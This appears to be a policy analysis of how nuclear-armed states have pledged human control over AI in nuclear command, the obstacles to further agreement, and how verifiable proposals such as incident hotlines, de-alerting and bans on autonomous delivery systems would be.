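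The European Leadership Network article recommends "de-alerting", or lengthening the time it takes to prepare weapons for launch. If crews stored warheads away from their missiles, no software, whether lawful, forbidden or faulty, could launch a nuclear strike within minutes. Inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warhead without seeing any code.

De-alerting has serious drawbacks. A state might fear losing its weapons before it could prepare them, and a rush to reload missiles in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Bombers are a better place to begin, because their crews need hours to reach a distant target and a leader can call them back.

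## What have nuclear-armed states agreed about AI, and what blocks more?

Governments have made a few political promises about AI in nuclear weapon programmes, mostly to do with human control. These promises are not legally binding and include no way to check whether states comply. No nuclear-armed state has taken weapons off alert because of AI, or let a rival inspect the computers in its command system.

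### The promises so far

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed promise in July 2022, in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the NPT. They promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted by Su and colleagues). The US repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and applied it to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so people must also take part in ending a nuclear war.

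The word "informing" matters most. Herbert Lin imagines a chain of software that gives a leader a recommendation with no human involved until the leader decides. Such a chain would be consistent with a promise that covered only the decision, but it would arguably violate this one, because nobody would have taken part in informing the leader.

Saalman notes that the Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, which leaves some doubt about the promise. But the administration had not withdrawn it, and General Cotton repeated the wording to Congress in March 2025. Congress had also stated as policy, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

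In September 2024, a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI (known as REAIM) produced a "Blueprint for Action". One of its points was "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. The 63 countries that endorsed it included the US, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not China or India.

China made its own promise two months later, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. This was progress, since the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in May 2024, had produced no joint statement. But the wording doesn't cover the information used to make that decision.

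In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for people to keep control of such systems. Nearly 120 states voted in favour, more than 40 abstained and fewer than ten voted against, among them the US, Russia, Britain and France. Three of these four had already promised human control in their own words, so their votes do not show that they want automatic launch. Presumably they did not want other states to write the rules for their command systems.

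The NPT review conference of May 2026 might have produced a common text, but it failed to agree on a final document.

The United States and China then resumed direct dealings. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The quoted passages do not mention nuclear weapons. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

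The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These communications may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, since officers would use them in any dangerous encounter, whether or not they knew AI was involved.

Early in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command. The exchange sounds useful for commercial AI, but it could easily leave out the systems that matter most here, such as missile-warning models, because they are not released.

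Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what outsiders know about their agreement comes from a television interview in which Bessent told CNBC that it requires people always to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This describes a proposal by Xi rather than something both men accepted. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and that the White House did not answer a request for further comment.

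Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase describes AI making military decisions with people "involved", which is weaker than the human control promised in the 2024 Lima statement. He was speaking off the cuff, though, so it would be unwise to read much into his grammar. The phrase "major military actions" surely includes a nuclear strike, and if both governments confirmed it in writing, it would extend the 2024 promise to conventional war. Until they do, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment.

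The same day, Trump and Xi met President Putin for a three-way summit. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, and Xi said every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) thought major agreements unlikely.

Of these arrangements, the incident channel comes closest to verification. If one government reports a fault, the other can compare the report with what its own sensors and networks recorded, but each government chooses what to report.

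### What states mean by human control

A person "in the loop" must approve an action before a machine takes it, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Su and colleagues find that states have not made clear which of these they mean, or which steps before a nuclear launch the promise covers.

| State | Official position on people and nuclear use |
|---|---|
| United States | People stay involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision |
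| United Kingdom and France | The same promise, made jointly with the US in 2022 |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024), and over "relevant weapon systems" (2025) |
| Pakistan | Endorsed human control and involvement in nuclear decisions in 2024 |
| Russia | No clear official position |
| India | No clear official position |
| Israel | No clear official position |
| North Korea | No clear official position on AI, but a 2022 law orders an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command |

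The US promises human control over nuclear weapons but only "human judgment" over conventional ones. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft the conventional rule, explains that talk of a human "in the loop" suggests someone supervises a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible with weapons such as guided missiles that steer themselves. In 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control", which other countries use, for the same reason.

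This distinction makes less sense for systems that can deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI tool that plans routes for a B-52 bomber, for example, might fall under different rules depending on which weapons the bomber is carrying. Saalman expects such dual-capable systems to complicate any shared rule.

China's wording, by contrast, has become less specific about nuclear weapons. In a white paper of November 2025, a year after the Lima statement, it called for human control over all "relevant weapon systems" and did not single out nuclear ones. The official English translation also introduced a new term, "human primacy". Saalman sees this as a sign that China's position may be shifting. The new wording could also be a broader promise, since it can include conventional weapons. China has not said which systems are relevant, so nobody outside its government can tell which interpretation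 is right.

Russia's position might depend on the state of the technology. In December 2024 the commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine tasks. He added that nuclear weapons require "constant human attention". Only the second reason would hold however much AI improved, so a rival hoping for a lasting Russian promise would want it to be based on that reason.

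India has told UN talks on conventional weapons that human judgement and oversight are "essential". But it defines full autonomy narrowly, as a weapon identifying, selecting and attacking a target with no human in the loop. It also wants any rules to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a person in or on the loop. If India applied the same approach to nuclear forces, a system that launched unless an officer stopped it might not count as autonomous.

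In North Korea's law, an "automatic" strike may mean that officers would carry out a plan their leader had approved in advance. The law does not say that a machine would give the order. Even so, a state with such a plan could formally keep a human decision to strike, though its leader might have made that decision years earlier.

The UN talks have produced a more practical list of what human control involves. According to a 2024 UN report that Su and colleagues summarise, operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission and switch the system off. Most of this would apply well to nuclear command. Being able to change the mission or switch the system off would help less, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Nearly all control over these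 missiles has to come before launch, which is another reason to prefer the 2022 wording to the narrower 2024 wording.

### The objection from states without nuclear weapons

Many non-nuclear states voted for the UN resolution. But Su and colleagues report that when the US sought support for its 2023 Political Declaration on responsible military AI, officials from some non-nuclear states questioned the sentence on human control over nuclear use. They privately feared it might legitimise the use of nuclear weapons. The US left the sentence out of the updated text.

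A government that believes any use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful will not want to sign a rule about the proper way to decide on their use. The rule might also help nuclear-armed states present themselves as responsible while they expand their arsenals.

The objection still seems mistaken about the likely effect. Removing the sentence did not make nuclear use less acceptable, and it left the declaration without a safeguard that these states would want in a crisis. It would be better to keep the sentence and add another saying that human control does not make nuclear use lawful or legitimate. The General Assembly vote suggests that many non-nuclear states can accept the principle when the text does not come from the United States.

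Some experts also complain that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a framework to enforce them. This is a fair criticism of the present texts, but it is a reason to add detail to the promises rather than drop them.

### The end of New START

The collapse of older agreements makes it harder to add that detail. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russia with no treaty limits on their long-range nuclear forces. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but the offer did not include inspections.

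The United States and Russia now have to guess more about each other's forces, and planners who are unsure tend to assume the worst. Both countries will rely more on satellites and on the AI that sorts the images. They are also losing the people who know how to run an inspection. An officer who has escorted Russian inspectors around an American missile base knows things about handling access and embarrassment that are hard to learn from a manual.

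But New START's expiry is a smaller obstacle to agreement on AI than it seems. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty also never covered software or command systems, so negotiators working on AI would have had to start almost from nothing even if it were still in force. The two countries can still agree on AI without first agreeing on warhead numbers, much as they set up a hotline nine years before their first treaty limits on long-range missiles. Retired inspectors could help design the new arrangements while they are still available.

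### Arsenals that depend on hiding

For a state with few weapons, the location of each one is a vital secret. Suppose an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one missile launcher, independently of the others. A state with 600 launchers can expect 60 to survive, and a state with 60 can expect six. If information leaked during an inspection raised the enemy's chance to 98 per cent, the larger state could still expect 12 survivors, but the smaller one could expect only about one, and its chance of losing every launcher would rise from 0.2 per cent (0.9⁶⁰) to 30 per cent (0.98⁶⁰).

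These numbers are invented, but researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described the same fear in 2018. They wrote that AI could help the US track mobile missile launchers, and that this worried both China and Russia. They pointed out that AI could cause trouble just by making a state's threat to retaliate less credible, even if the state could still retaliate. That state might then build more weapons, or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. American officials have claimed that China may be moving towards a launch-on-warning posture.

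Large arsenals depend on hiding too. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that AI and better sensors threaten American submarines, and suggested that the US consider mobile land-based missiles as a supplement.

Fear of exposing hidden forces is a good reason to refuse some inspections, but it doesn't justify refusing all rules. In Lima, China was able to promise human control without revealing where it keeps its launchers. States with small arsenals might also gain from rules on how others behave near their forces. Su and colleagues suggest adapting two US-Soviet agreements, on incidents at sea (1972) and on dangerous military activities (1989). A similar agreement could restrict what uncrewed vessels may do around another country's submarines. It would not require base inspections, because the affected navy would often notice a violation.

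The Tsinghua researchers also saw some benefits in AI. Better reconnaissance might give leaders more reliable information about a rival's intentions when trust is low, and AI might help to verify disarmament at nuclear facilities. Both points are plausible, though better reconnaissance may also frighten the government being watched.

### The four states outside the treaty

An agreement among the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises would cover only ten of the 36 possible pairs among all nine. The other four, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, have only about 510 of the world's 12,187 warheads, or 4 per cent. But an agreement without them would omit India and Pakistan, which fought each other in May 2025.

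During that conflict India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

A leader with 30 seconds to respond to a missile can't consult anyone, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI for faster warning. It would be safer for Pakistan to make sure enough of its weapons could survive a single strike, so that it could wait to see what the missile did before responding. A promise of human control means little if the humans have only 30 seconds to decide, so warning time deserves as much attention as AI.

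India seems the easiest of the other three to bring in. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and since 2003 it has said publicly that only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise their use. Declaring that no AI will make this decision would therefore require very little change in its policy. Retired Indian military analysts have also argued for human oversight. But in Saalman's experience with India's envoys to the UN, Indian officials have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

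Israel's silence about its arsenal rules out a detailed declaration, but Israel could still support a general rule that applied to "any state". North Korea would be harder to bring into an agreement because it has a law on automatic strikes and poor relations with nearly everyone who might ask about that law.

Pakistan's endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint shows that a state outside the NPT can accept the principle. The treaty makes it awkward to negotiate with such states as nuclear powers, but they can still make their own declarations.

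### The pursuit of advantage

Governments also hold back from further agreement because they hope AI will give them an edge. Su and colleagues think the attraction of operating "at machine speed" may lead nuclear-armed states to use more AI, whatever they have said about human control. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. After that month's summit, Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

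Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve US dominance and argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for them, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters article published in The Straits Times. These controls were already a problem at the May 2024 talks, where the US wanted to discuss managing competition while China wanted to ease limits on its access to advanced technology. Disputes over AI chips continued around the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Russia has argued that it is too early to discuss frameworks for governing AI while states lack a common understanding of the technology.

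Bessent told CNBC that the US must stay ahead in AI, but that a human role in launching major operations has "nothing to do with competition". He is surely right about the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country with submarines at sea gains almost nothing by letting software decide a few minutes faster, and it risks a catastrophe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks.

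The answer is weaker for uses of AI beyond the final decision. AI that finds targets or interprets warning data could give a state a real military advantage, so states would be tempted to cheat on rules limiting those uses. Chan himself thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Where to negotiate

No existing forum is well placed to negotiate limits on AI in nuclear weapons among all nine nuclear-armed states. Four of them are outside the NPT and the meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional arms, which does not cover nuclear weapons. China and India did not endorse the REAIM texts. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva includes all nine states, but it works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s.

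China and the United States also divide responsibility for AI and nuclear weapons differently. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles both, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work. A Chinese diplomat with instructions on nuclear weapons may therefore meet an American who has none. The most prominent American spokesman in the current dialogue is the Treasury secretary, although missile warning is outside the Treasury's usual work.

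Su and colleagues think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic for now. They propose using existing forums to reduce particular risks, and suggest that a UN study could collect each state's views on which risks are most urgent. This seems sensible but slow. Governments could also do without a new forum for a while by making matching declarations. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states could publish the same two sentences on human control without meeting the others or recognising any state's status as a nuclear power.

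### Proposals from September and July 2026

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the American and Chinese governments. Both had taken part in a long-running dialogue between experts from the two countries. They worried that an AI might disrupt a nuclear command network or start a cyberattack, leaving the victim only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it.

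Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also calls for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

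The Lima statement covers only nuclear use, so the rules on cyberattacks address a gap. A cyberattack that blinds a warning system could start a nuclear war that no human or machine had decided on beforehand.

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous systems for delivering nuclear weapons. They think no such system is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. Russia may be less willing to accept one, since it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban would probably have to cover all autonomous vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, or a state could avoid it by calling its drones conventional.

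The Rome Declaration of July 2026 also concerns AI and nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network wants governments to go further by adopting the "firebreaks" it proposes around AI tools and by de-alerting nuclear weapons.

These ideas differ a good deal in how much another state could check.

| Proposal | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Whether someone answers test calls, and how soon | Whether the message is true |
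| Shared definition of human control | The published text | Whether armed forces follow it |
| Only people may start certain cyberattacks | Traces of an attack on its own networks | Who or what gave the order |
| No AI decision on nuclear use | Cabling and records of human steps, if the host allows it | Software added or changed later |
| No autonomous nuclear delivery systems | Large vehicles, their bases and their tests | An autonomous mode in a vehicle that normally has an operator |
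| Firebreaks around nuclear systems | Physical separation, if the host allows it | Bad advice that people pass on |
| De-alerting | Whether a declared missile carries a warhead | Undeclared missiles |

The hotline is the cheapest to set up and the easiest to test, but it may fail in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes, before Chinese officials were ready to talk.

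The two governments could deal with part of this problem in advance by agreeing on a few short messages, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", and authorising duty officers to send them without asking anyone. Regular test calls would show whether the officers had that authority in practice. If a test call went unanswered for three days, Washington would at least learn of the problem before a crisis. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could agree there on who answers the calls even if they resolve nothing else.
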